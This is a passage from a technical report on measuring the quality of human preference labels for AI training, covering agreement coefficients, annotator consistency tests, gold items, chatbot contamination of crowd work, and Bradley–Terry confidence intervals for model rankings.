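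Wang and colleagues filtered the preferences more mechanically. Three to five annotators scored each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to each other, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average score rounded to zero, 22% of those left, raised it to 0.878. Together, the two steps removed about 30% of the pairs.

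Filtering produces much of such a rise automatically. If five annotators chose their scores at random, at least three would favour the same response, and three scores on the same side of zero are never more than two points apart. Every pair would therefore pass the first filter, and the weighted kappa of the retained scores would be above 0.8. With three annotators per pair, the filter would reject about 72% of randomly scored pairs, but the remaining scores would again look consistent. The raw figure of 0.489 shows that Nvidia's annotators were not guessing, but the filtered figure alone could not have ruled out guessing.

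*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same outlier rule on a much larger dataset of over 40,000 pairs. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and weighted kappa after filtering was 0.890. Wang and colleagues attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and divisive pairs, but the filtered figure can't show how much each contributed.

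Weighted kappa also depends on how widely annotators spread their scores. In HelpSteer3-Preference it was 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for prompts in languages other than English, where annotators gave milder scores, with a standard deviation of 1.70 against 2.04. Weighted kappa is roughly 1 − D/(2s²), where D is the average squared gap between two annotators and s is the standard deviation of the scores. Using the published standard deviation of the final scores for s, D is about 0.87 for the general prompts and 0.83 for the multilingual ones. The multilingual annotators therefore disagreed by about the same amount, and their kappa was lower because their scores were closer together. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor for the general prompts may have trained annotators to give stronger verdicts, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Such training could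 raise kappa without making any label more accurate.

By contrast, PADMÉ filtered pairs without using the human votes. Two language models compared the transcripts in each pair, and the pair was kept only if both models preferred the intended winner, the transcript whose agent had the better instructions. This removed 46 of the 150 pairs. The human majority matched the intended winner on 73% of pairs before filtering and 85% afterwards, but agreement among the human annotators improved only slightly, with alpha rising from 0.35 to 0.38.

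| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Labels per item | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Compare two responses | – | 4 | Weighted κ 0.27 | – |
| HelpSteer2 | Rate helpfulness, 0–4 | About 1,000 | 3–5 | Weighted κ 0.47 | 0.79 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Compare two responses | Same pool | 3–5 | Weighted κ 0.49 | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Compare two responses | Over 6,400 | 3–5 | – | 0.89 |
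| PADMÉ | Compare two transcripts | 6 | 3 | α 0.35 | 0.38 |

A filtered dataset's agreement coefficient describes only the labels that were kept, so a buyer also needs the coefficient from before filtering and the share of pairs removed. The filtered dataset may well be better to train on, but training experiments are needed to test that.

### One annotator, two answers

Agreement coefficients compare answers from different people, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether one person gives similar answers to the same question. Both of their datasets contain ratings instead of preference pairs, so the results don't convert into a flip rate. In PRISM, people chat with AI models and score the replies out of 100. In the other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

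Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings. They called an annotator inconsistent on two similar items if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 comparisons were inconsistent in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). But an appendix gives 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, based on about 44,000 comparisons. The higher rate fits better with the average gap of 23.7 points reported for PRISM. If 80% of the gaps were below 15 points, the rest would have to average more than 60, but the average was 35 when the items were identical.

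The PluriHarms rate is harder to interpret because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of those pairs differ in meaning. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. A careful annotator could rate these more than 15 points apart. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, 16.7% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart.

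Even these three pairs vary in how good they are as evidence. Two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems had average ratings of 80 and 65, so the annotators as a group treated them as different requests. Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Some rated the first question higher and others the second, which looks much more like instability.

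PRISM also has exact repeats, in which one annotator scored the same reply by the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where these scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same routine answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, a political science term for answers by people who hold no opinion on the question, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one annotator scored a neutral reply about Kanye West at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Four cases looked like inattention or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

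The classification depends on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly care about. It also covers only inconsistent cases, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The matched cases had the same prompt, reply and model but not necessarily the same preceding conversation, and that earlier conversation could change how good a reply is.

To find the effect on majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

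$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of as many randomly chosen ratings by the same annotator}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings of unrelated prompts. Most annotators averaged below 1. The half of annotators with the lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Since the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, but the paper's abstract gives the full 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent annotators.

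The abstract also states that filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The simulation repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took their majority label, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from all of them, changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure probably describes how often the two halves disagree.

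Dropping annotators at random would also flip some labels. If the share of people who call a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the prompts, removing a random half of the annotators would flip about six majority labels. Filtering by the annotators' ratio flipped seventeen, well above six, so the ratio seems related to their verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

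The ratio may also not measure inconsistency, because PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts. One annotator might rate five prompts on a theme 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, while another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in order of severity. The second annotator's ratings have a far higher variance within the theme, even if they would give the same ratings again next week. A high ratio may partly reflect finer distinctions between prompts, and the annotators who draw those distinctions may also find more of the prompts acceptable.

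### Unstable answers or different values

Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement in their PluriHarms ratings as evidence of different values. Harm ratings tended to be higher from annotators who had seen more abuse online or used social media more often, and lower from those who were more educated, male or liberal. Some traits mattered only in combination, or only for certain kinds of prompt. On this view, removing the more permissive half of the annotators excludes the views of a group with a different standard of harm.

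The measured link to people's backgrounds is weak, though. Annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% once the model included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits what traits could explain, but 6.9% is still less than a tenth of the variance that the prompt features leave unexplained. The rest could be noise or stable differences that a questionnaire misses, since two people of the same age, education and politics can disagree about edgy jokes. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for inconsistency with a questionnaire.

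*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* argues that whether disagreement counts as error depends on the task. Disagreement about how many words a document contains is error, while disagreement about whether a text is sexist may be legitimate. The paper also cites a study of television violence in which forcing agreement led researchers to put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

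Better data could test the two readings directly. A developer would need several annotators on each preference pair, and each annotator would have to judge some of the pairs again after a delay. Let W be the share of repeats on which people match their own earlier choice, and A the usual agreement between different people. If all disagreement comes from independent slips and guesses, a person's second answer is no closer to their first than a colleague's would be, and W equals A. If it all comes from settled differences, W is 1. The stable share of the disagreement is therefore

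$$\frac{W - A}{1 - A}$$

Two PADMÉ annotators agreed 67.6% of the time on average. If annotators had repeated their own choices 85% of the time, stable differences between them would account for (0.85 − 0.676)/(1 − 0.676), or about 54%, of their disagreement. This calculation can't be done for preference pairs in PRISM or PluriHarms. PluriHarms annotators never rated the same prompt twice, and PRISM has repeated ratings but no matching figure for agreement between people.

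A high W would not settle the matter, because people can remember their earlier answer, repeat the same mistake, or consistently read an instruction differently from their colleagues. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. To distinguish misunderstandings from differences in values, the developer could clarify the instructions or point out an error that one annotator missed, then ask again. Someone who had misread the task or the response would probably change their answer, while someone with different values would have no reason to.

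### Measurements without a correct answer

None of these datasets has an independently verified answer for each item, so their coefficients can't establish a flip rate. PADMÉ's results are consistent with a flip rate of about 0.20 if errors are independent, at least 0.16 if errors may be related, and possibly zero if every disagreement is a close call.

PADMÉ's intended winners are based on what the agents were told to do, so they are not a reliable answer key for which agent did better. The human majority disagreed with the intended winner on 40 of the 150 pairs. The annotators may have misjudged the transcripts in some of these pairs, and in others the agent with the better instructions may have done a worse job.

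Comparisons of agreement between datasets are also unreliable. Li and colleagues took 84% of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale to provoke disagreement, so their annotators would probably agree more on ordinary prompts. PADMÉ used six colleagues with similar training, while HelpSteer3-Preference used thousands of contractors around the world. To learn whether one group of annotators is more reliable than another, a developer has to give both groups the same pairs and instructions, and calculate agreement before removing any labels.

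## Testing annotators with gold items, attention checks and repeated items

Agreement coefficients describe a group of annotators, so a developer deciding whether to keep one person's labels usually mixes test items into that person's work.

An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it will get right, such as a prompt with a line telling the annotator to choose the second response. Failing one is good evidence that the annotator wasn't reading. Someone who can't say which of two proofs is sound can still follow the instruction, so passing is no evidence of judgement. A gold item looks like ordinary work, but the developer has settled its answer in advance. It can reveal mistakes and biases as well as inattention, provided the gold answer doesn't contain the same mistake or bias. A repeated item needs no correct answer. The annotator sees the same pair twice, some time apart, and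 the developer compares the two choices. A mismatch suggests guessing or an unsettled preference, but the comparison can't detect a mistake the annotator makes both times.

### Pass rates and the number of items

The model from Liu and colleagues, in which an annotator is careful on a share q of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest, predicts how people will do on these tests. Suppose a careful person gives the gold answer with probability g. An annotator then passes a gold item either by being careful and right or by making a lucky guess:

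$$P(\text{pass}) = qg + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + q\left(g - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

For repeated items, let r be the probability that a careful person makes the same choice both times. Two coin flips match half of the time, so

$$P(\text{match}) = qr + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + q\left(r - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The formula for repeated items assumes that an annotator who is careful with a pair the first time is also careful the second time. If attention instead varies independently between the two, the probability that both answers are careful is q², which replaces q in the formula. With q = 0.6 and r = 0.95, the match rate would be 66% instead of 77%. A manager who applied the original formula to that 66% would estimate q at 0.36 instead of 0.6 and think the annotator much less careful than they are.

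Now suppose the developer wants to tell a fully careful annotator (q = 1) from one who is careful 60% of the time. The developer accepts a 5% chance of flagging the careful annotator and wants 90% power to catch the other. If g = 0.95, the pass rates are p₁ = 95% and p₀ = 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 77%, and the usual approximation gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.359 + 0.539}{0.18}\right)^2 \approx 25$$

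An exact calculation gives slightly more, because nobody can miss a fraction of an item. With 28 gold items, flagging anyone who misses four or more meets both targets. The number climbs quickly when careful people are less sure of the answer:

| Careful person's pass or match rate (g or r) | Rate at q = 0.6 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 25 |
| 90% | 74% | 44 |
| 80% | 68% | 110 |
| 73% | 64% | 214 |
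| 70% | 62% | 296 |

Smaller lapses are also harder to detect. At g = 0.95, distinguishing q = 1 from q = 0.8 takes about 80 items. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a company expects annotators to be careful on 95% of pairs and penalises them below 80%. Distinguishing those two levels takes about 170 items.

Attention checks need fewer items because careful people almost never fail them, so a single failure is enough to flag someone. An annotator with q = 0.6 passes each check 80% of the time, so 11 checks give just over 90% power to catch them. With two checks, they pass both 64% of the time. These figures assume that people pay as much attention to the checks as to other items, which is doubtful when the checks look different.

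The developer also has to know g or r. A 77% pass rate could come from either an annotator with q = 0.6 on items that careful people get right 95% of the time, or a fully careful annotator on items that careful people get right 77% of the time. The developer can estimate g or r by first giving the items to a few supervised annotators.

### Expert checks and repeated items

Many companies have an expert relabel some of each annotator's pairs and count the matches. The same formula applies, but g is now the probability that a careful annotator matches the expert, which is low on close calls. If 70% of careful people prefer the first response, and the expert answers as one of them would, a careful annotator matches the expert on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of such pairs. Telling q = 1 from q = 0.6 would then take about 2,050 comparisons. If the company knew the majority's answer and used it as the key,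 g would be 0.70 and about 300 comparisons would be enough.

Liu and colleagues used mostly reward models to estimate how careful people would divide on each pair in four real datasets, then calculated the lowest combined rate of false alarms and misses that any test could achieve. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, it took roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator to make that rate reasonably small. Skywork required far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. These are lower bounds that assume the division among careful people is known exactly, so a real expert would need to check more labels. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly audit would mean relabelling a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with the budget for this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, though it would then have to check the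 experts' work.

Repeated items avoid the problem of differing tastes because they compare each annotator's choices with that annotator's own earlier choices. They need fewer items than expert checks whenever careful annotators match their own earlier choices more often than they match the expert. For example, if careful annotators match an expert on 73% of pairs and themselves on 90%, the expert check takes 214 pairs and the repeated-item test takes 44. Each repeat requires one extra label and no expert time.

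The repeated-item test's advantage depends on how stable careful people's choices are. If r is only 0.75, the test needs about 175 pairs, little better than the expert. Ghafouri and colleagues' repeated ratings suggest that some careful people change their answers. Memory can also make careless people look careful, because a remembered guess counts as a match.

Repeated items cannot reveal a consistent bias, however many are used. An annotator who always chooses the longer response matches their own earlier choice every time, and with r = 0.90 the formula would put their careful share at an impossible 1.25. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response also matches every time if the responses stay in the same positions, but the developer can detect this habit by swapping the positions on the repeat, because the annotator's choices will then never match.

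### Choosing gold items

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for choosing gold items. The answer should be highly certain, because on a pair that divides people evenly, a thoughtful choice looks the same as a random one. The items should also have the same format as ordinary pairs and come from the same kind of data, so that annotators treat them the same way. The paper recommends a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred, and warns that annotators can easily game the system if there are too few.

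To test the criteria, Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked each to choose the safer response in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the pairs were tests, and people who passed both received a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 participants, the tests were gold items that looked like the other pairs. For the other 45, the researchers added a sentence to the same two pairs telling participants that this was an attention check and which response to choose.

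In the gold-item group, people who passed both tests chose correctly on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for people who failed at least one. In the attention-check group, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was 11 points with gold items and 7 with attention checks, and Liu and colleagues conclude that gold items identify good annotators better.

The experiment is too small to establish this. If each answer is treated as an independent draw, the 4-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of at least 5 points. The seven other pairs were also designed to have fairly clear answers, so the results can't show how well gold items predict performance on harder work. Two items are also far too few to judge an individual, since someone with q = 0.6 would pass both about 59% of the time at g = 0.95. The attention checks were flawed too. One added a sentence telling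 people to choose a response about humiliating a former partner on social media, although the task was to choose the safer response. Anyone who weighed both responses but overlooked that sentence would probably have failed.

Paying people by their test results also changes how they work. If a bonus depends on reaching a fixed pass mark, annotators have a reason to be only as careful as the mark requires, and a longer, more precise test lets them aim closer to it. Both papers measure how far the developer falls short of what it could achieve by observing effort directly. With an all-or-nothing bonus, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test items. In the earlier paper, Liu and colleagues show that when pay rises steadily with the share of items passed, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. By these rates, going from 25 to 100 items cuts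 the shortfall by a factor of about 2.4 with an all-or-nothing bonus and by a factor of 4 with proportional pay.

### Gold answers that are wrong or too easy

Errors in the gold answers lower careful annotators' scores the most. Suppose one gold answer in twenty is wrong. A careful annotator who would otherwise pass 95% of the items then passes 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. In the 28-item test above, the chance of flagging this annotator rises from 5% to 27%.

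Developers can reduce the risk of wrong gold answers by having several experts label each candidate item separately and keeping only the items on which they all agree. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will all agree on 73% of pairs and be wrong on about one in 700 of those. If otherwise reliable annotators keep missing a gold item, it is worth rechecking, because the gold answer may be wrong.

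Written criteria also help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and AI labelling to build preference data, gave its human annotators a guideline for verifying and labelling pairs. Each pair's record includes how objective and how controversial the task is, which helps in deciding whether the pair can have a gold answer. AI judges then labelled further pairs using much the same guideline and up to eight examples from the gold set, so an error in a gold answer could spread to many other labels.

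Reward models offer a cheaper way to find candidate gold items. In the golden-questions paper, Liu and colleagues rank pairs by how certain a reward model is about the winner and suggest that experts then filter the top of the list. On most of the six preference datasets they checked, the model's choice matched the recorded label for over 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. But the model and the original annotators may share a bias, so the recorded labels are not an independent standard. UltraFeedback's labels are based on GPT-4 ratings, so that part of the check compared one AI system with another.

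Gold items chosen by unanimous expert agreement or high reward model confidence tend to be easy pairs. Easy items are suitable for measuring attention, but their pass rate overstates accuracy on the rest of the work. Suppose two fully careful annotators both score 95% on easy gold items. On hard pairs, the one who knows the subject is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. If half of the workload is hard, their flip rates are 12.5% and 22.5%, although the gold-item scores would imply 5% for both.

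A separate set of hard gold items would reveal the difference. Telling 80% accuracy from 60% takes about 41 items at the same error rates as before, and experts need time to settle the correct answers. Close calls have no correct answer, so gold items can't test annotators on them.

### Estimating accuracy without gold answers

A developer who has several labels on each pair can estimate annotators' accuracy from the labels alone. The calculation that turned three PADMÉ kappas into three flip rates was a simple case. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979 and applied it to doctors' assessments of the same patients. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can estimate a separate error rate for each annotator and each correct answer.

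The method usually starts by treating the majority's choice on each pair as provisionally correct. It calculates each annotator's flip rate against those choices, then estimates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to annotators with low flip rates. It uses these probabilities to recalculate the flip rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three annotators have estimated flip rates of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40, and both responses are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. The first annotator chooses response A and the other two choose response B. The odds in favour of A are

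$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{(0.80/0.20) \times (0.60/0.40)} = \frac{19}{6} \approx 3.2$$

Response A is therefore correct with a probability of about 76%, even though it lost the vote two to one.

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every pair has a correct answer, so it counts minority preferences as errors even when the two responses are close. Most annotators also have to do better than chance, because flipping every correct answer and swapping each annotator's accuracy with their error rate would fit the votes equally well. The assumption most likely to fail is that annotators make mistakes independently, because hard pairs and shared biases tend to lead them to the same mistakes.

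Copying completely violates the assumption that annotators make errors independently. For example, suppose five annotators label the same pairs. Three paste every pair into the same chatbot, which is right on 75% of them, and the other two work independently and are right on 90%. The three copiers always agree, which under the independence assumption can only mean that they are never wrong. The method therefore estimates their flip rate as 0, when it is actually 25%. The two independent annotators match the chatbot on only 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of pairs, so the method estimates their flip rate as 30%, three times its true value. A developer who dismissed the two annotators with the worst ratings would lose the only ones who label the pairs themselves.

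### When AI systems take the tests

AI systems can now pass nearly all standard attention checks. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini to fill in online surveys by itself. It had a prompt of about 500 words, an invented background for each run, and software that imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are too hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, which would have exposed it if it had completed them.

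A program's ability to pass the checks does not show that such programs are common among survey respondents. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that the program never had to build a credible account on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over time, and that Westwood withheld the code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their letter.

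In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 AI-detection tests on commercial AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Only five tests caught many agents while passing nearly all of the people, and attention checks were not among them. The best test looked for inhuman typing patterns. Others used hidden text that only a machine would read, or questions that few people could answer. Of the in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. Across seven online platforms, that share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate.

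Some of those failures may be people who looked up or pasted answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a preprint funded by Prolific found far fewer suspect responses. Prolific's detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were poor, while chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, which suggested that the flagged responses came from older scripted bots. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the detector. Still, both studies found large differences between platforms and by far the worst results on Mechanical Turk.

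People who consult a chatbot while working are probably a bigger problem than fully automatic agents. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, puts reported use of language models in text-heavy crowd work at close to one third. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. None of these figures come from preference labelling, but comparing two long responses is also text-heavy and tempting to hand to a chatbot.

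Seeing a model's answer first can somewhat influence even careful annotators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowd workers made over 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident and shifted their labels towards the model's, but didn't make them faster. AI models also scored much higher when evaluated against these assisted labels.

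As a result, failing an attention check is still informative, but passing one no longer shows that a person read the item. Suppose a workforce is 80% careful people, 10% inattentive people with q = 0.6, and 10% AI agents like Westwood's. A developer gives everyone 11 attention checks and rejects anyone who fails one. This removes over 90% of the inattentive people but only about 2% of the agents, so the agents' share of the remaining workforce rises from 10% to 10.8%.

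Gold items and repeated items don't reliably catch annotators who copy from a chatbot either. A chatbot will do well on gold items that another AI system picked for their obvious answers, and AI judges usually repeat their verdicts. Under the careful-share model, someone who copies from a chatbot therefore looks like an annotator with q close to 1. Their labels do contain little random noise, but they reflect the chatbot's biases instead of the human judgement the developer paid for.

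*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes to address this by measuring what information the labels contain beyond the chatbot's answers. Of the five annotators above, the three copiers chose the first response on every pair where the chatbot did, so their labels add nothing. The two honest annotators each chose it on 70% of those pairs. If they had no information beyond the chatbot's choice, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of those pairs, but they agree on 82%. The developer has to guess which models people are using, and the comparison becomes less reliable if the guess is wrong.

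Developers can also look at how annotators work, including how they type. A preference label takes only one click, but developers could collect typing data by asking for a short written reason on some pairs. Zhang and colleagues advise changing the tests regularly, because the only agent that escaped them entirely had a designer who knew the tests in advance. That agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1, so using it would have lost money. Cost may not deter the use of such agents in preference labelling, where a human label can cost the buyer a dollar or more and one session can include dozens of pairs.

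## Confidence intervals from the Bradley–Terry model

After deciding whose labels to keep, a developer estimates how much better one language model is than another and how uncertain that estimate is. When the Bradley–Terry model scores whole language models instead of single responses, the difference between two language models' scores is the log-odds that the first beats the second.

### From votes to an interval

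Suppose a new model wins 560 of 1,000 independent votes against the old one. Let d be the new model's score minus the old model's. For any value of d, the formula gives the probability of getting exactly these votes, and maximum likelihood chooses the d that makes this probability as large as possible. The logarithm is easier to work with:

$$\ell(d) = 560 \log \sigma(d) + 440 \log\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big), \qquad \ell'(d) = 560 - 1000\,\sigma(d)$$

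The slope is zero when σ(d) = 0.56, so the estimate is d = ln(560/440) ≈ 0.24.

The standard error depends on how sharply ℓ curves at its peak. With a sharp peak, values slightly away from 0.24 make the votes much less probable, so only a narrow range of d is plausible. Here

$$-\ell''(d) = 1000\,\sigma(d)\big(1-\sigma(d)\big) = 1000 \times 0.56 \times 0.44 = 246.4, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{246.4}} \approx 0.064$$

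The 95% interval is 0.24 ± 1.96 × 0.064, or about 0.12 to 0.37.

Public rankings usually express scores in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, multiplies the log-odds by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds 1,000 so that the average model scores 1,000. On this scale, the new model leads by about 42 points, with an interval of roughly 20 to 64. As a win rate, that interval is 53% to 59%, the same as the ordinary interval for a percentage.

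Lopsided results leave more doubt about the size of a gap. If the new model had won 950 of the 1,000 votes, the curvature would be only 47.5 and the interval would extend 49 points either way instead of 22.

### Scores for many models

With more than two models, the developer fits all the scores at once to make the full set of votes as probable as possible. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, finds the fit with a simple loop. If θ = e^score is a model's strength, w_i is the number of wins for model i, and n_ik is the number of votes between models i and k, each step sets

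$$\theta_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i}{\sum_k n_{ik}/(\theta_i + \theta_k)}$$

This raises the strength of a model that has won more often than predicted and lowers the strength of one that has won less often. The loop stops when the strengths barely change.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's score changes no prediction, so the software has to set a reference point, such as an average of 1,000 or a score of zero for one model. Comparing two models also requires a chain of votes connecting them. If voters compare A only with B, and C only with D, their votes provide no evidence about A against C, because the scores of A and B could rise together without affecting the fit.

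A connected set of comparisons may still have no finite solution. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1957 result by Ford that finite scores require each group to have beaten the other at least once, however the models are divided into two groups. A new model that wins its first 20 votes fails this condition because it has no losses, and its score has no finite estimate because a higher score always makes 20 wins more probable. The developer can collect more votes or add a penalty that keeps scores finite. Another option is to report an exact 95% binomial interval for the model's win rate, which runs from 83% to 100%.

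Indirect comparisons help, but less than direct ones. Suppose A, B and C are about equally good, and A and B have never been compared directly, but each has 1,000 votes against C. The variances of the two gaps add, so the standard error of A's lead over B is √(1/250 + 1/250) ≈ 0.089. 500 direct votes between A and B would give the same standard error as these 2,000 indirect votes.

### Why overlapping bars mislead

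Leaderboards often draw an error bar around each model's score. To compare two models, a reader needs the variance of the difference:

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The bars show the two variances but not the covariance, which can be large. Suppose A has a 42-point lead over B from 1,000 direct votes, and each has only 100 votes against C, whose score is fixed at zero. Each model's bar extends about 49 points either way because its position relative to C is uncertain. The bars overlap heavily, but A and B share most of that uncertainty. If the votes overstate C's strength, the estimated scores for A and B are both too low. The interval for the difference is 42 ± 21, which clearly favours A. Combining the bars as if they were independent would give 42 ± 70.

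Treating the scores as independent can also make the interval for their difference too narrow. In the two-model test with the average fixed at 1,000, the scores are 1,021 and 979, each with an error bar of ±11. Assuming independence gives a difference of 42 ± 15, but the correct interval is 42 ± 22. The covariance is negative because, with the average fixed, raising one score lowers the other.

### Likelihood, sandwich and bootstrap intervals

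The interval from the curvature assumes that votes are independent and that the Bradley–Terry formula describes the real win rates. A sandwich interval drops the assumption about the formula by measuring how far the votes actually scatter around the fitted predictions. If J is the curvature and K is the scatter, the variance is

$$V = J^{-1} K J^{-1}$$

The sandwich estimator is named for K's position between the two copies of J⁻¹. In the two-model test, the 560 votes coded 1 are each 0.44 above the predicted 0.56, and the 440 coded 0 are each 0.56 below it. K is the sum of the squared differences, 560 × 0.44² + 440 × 0.56² = 246.4. This equals J, so the standard error is again 0.064. With many models, K and J differ when no set of scores fits all the win rates.

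The bootstrap works as it does for alpha, except that the analyst resamples votes and refits every score each time. The middle 95% of the differences between two models' refitted scores is a 95% confidence interval for the gap between their scores.

| Interval | Chance in the votes | Win rates that don't fit the formula | Dependence between votes | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Yes | No | No | No |
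| Sandwich | Yes | Yes | If computed by group | No |
| Bootstrap | Yes | Yes | If it redraws whole groups | No |

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared sandwich and bootstrap confidence intervals on 213,576 votes from their website, where visitors see replies from two anonymous models and pick one. The two kinds of interval were often indistinguishable. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples and slightly narrower in large ones, so the researchers chose them for the site's leaderboard.

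### Votes that depend on each other

All of these calculations understate the uncertainty if they treat related votes as independent. One annotator who likes long answers may cast 20 votes that share this bias, and one badly worded prompt may mislead everyone who sees it. *RankJudge* clusters its sandwich standard errors by conversation pair for this reason, since an ambiguous pair tends to mislead many judges.

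Suppose that 50 annotators cast 20 votes each in the 1,000-vote test. The new model's long-run win rate averages 56%, but it varies between annotators with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Two votes by the same person then have a correlation ρ of about 0.1, and the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.1 = 2.9$$

The interval becomes √2.9 ≈ 1.7 times as wide, so the range for the 42-point lead is about 5 to 79 points. A bootstrap accounts for this if it draws 50 annotators at a time with replacement and keeps each annotator's votes together. The same method works for prompts.

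In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), four language models each wrote a research proposal for each of 200 contexts, giving six pairs per context and 1,200 in total. Resampling whole contexts instead of single pairs widened the models' intervals by 11% to 27%, as if there had been only about 740 to 970 independent pairs. Even so, the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

The right unit to resample depends on what the developer wants to generalise to. Resampling prompts shows how the result might change with new prompts, and resampling annotators does the same for new people. When both matter, a two-way sandwich adds the variance grouped by prompt to the variance grouped by annotator and subtracts the vote-level variance, which the sum counts twice. None of these corrections is reliable with only a handful of annotators, because a sample of, say, five people is too small to estimate how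 much annotators differ.

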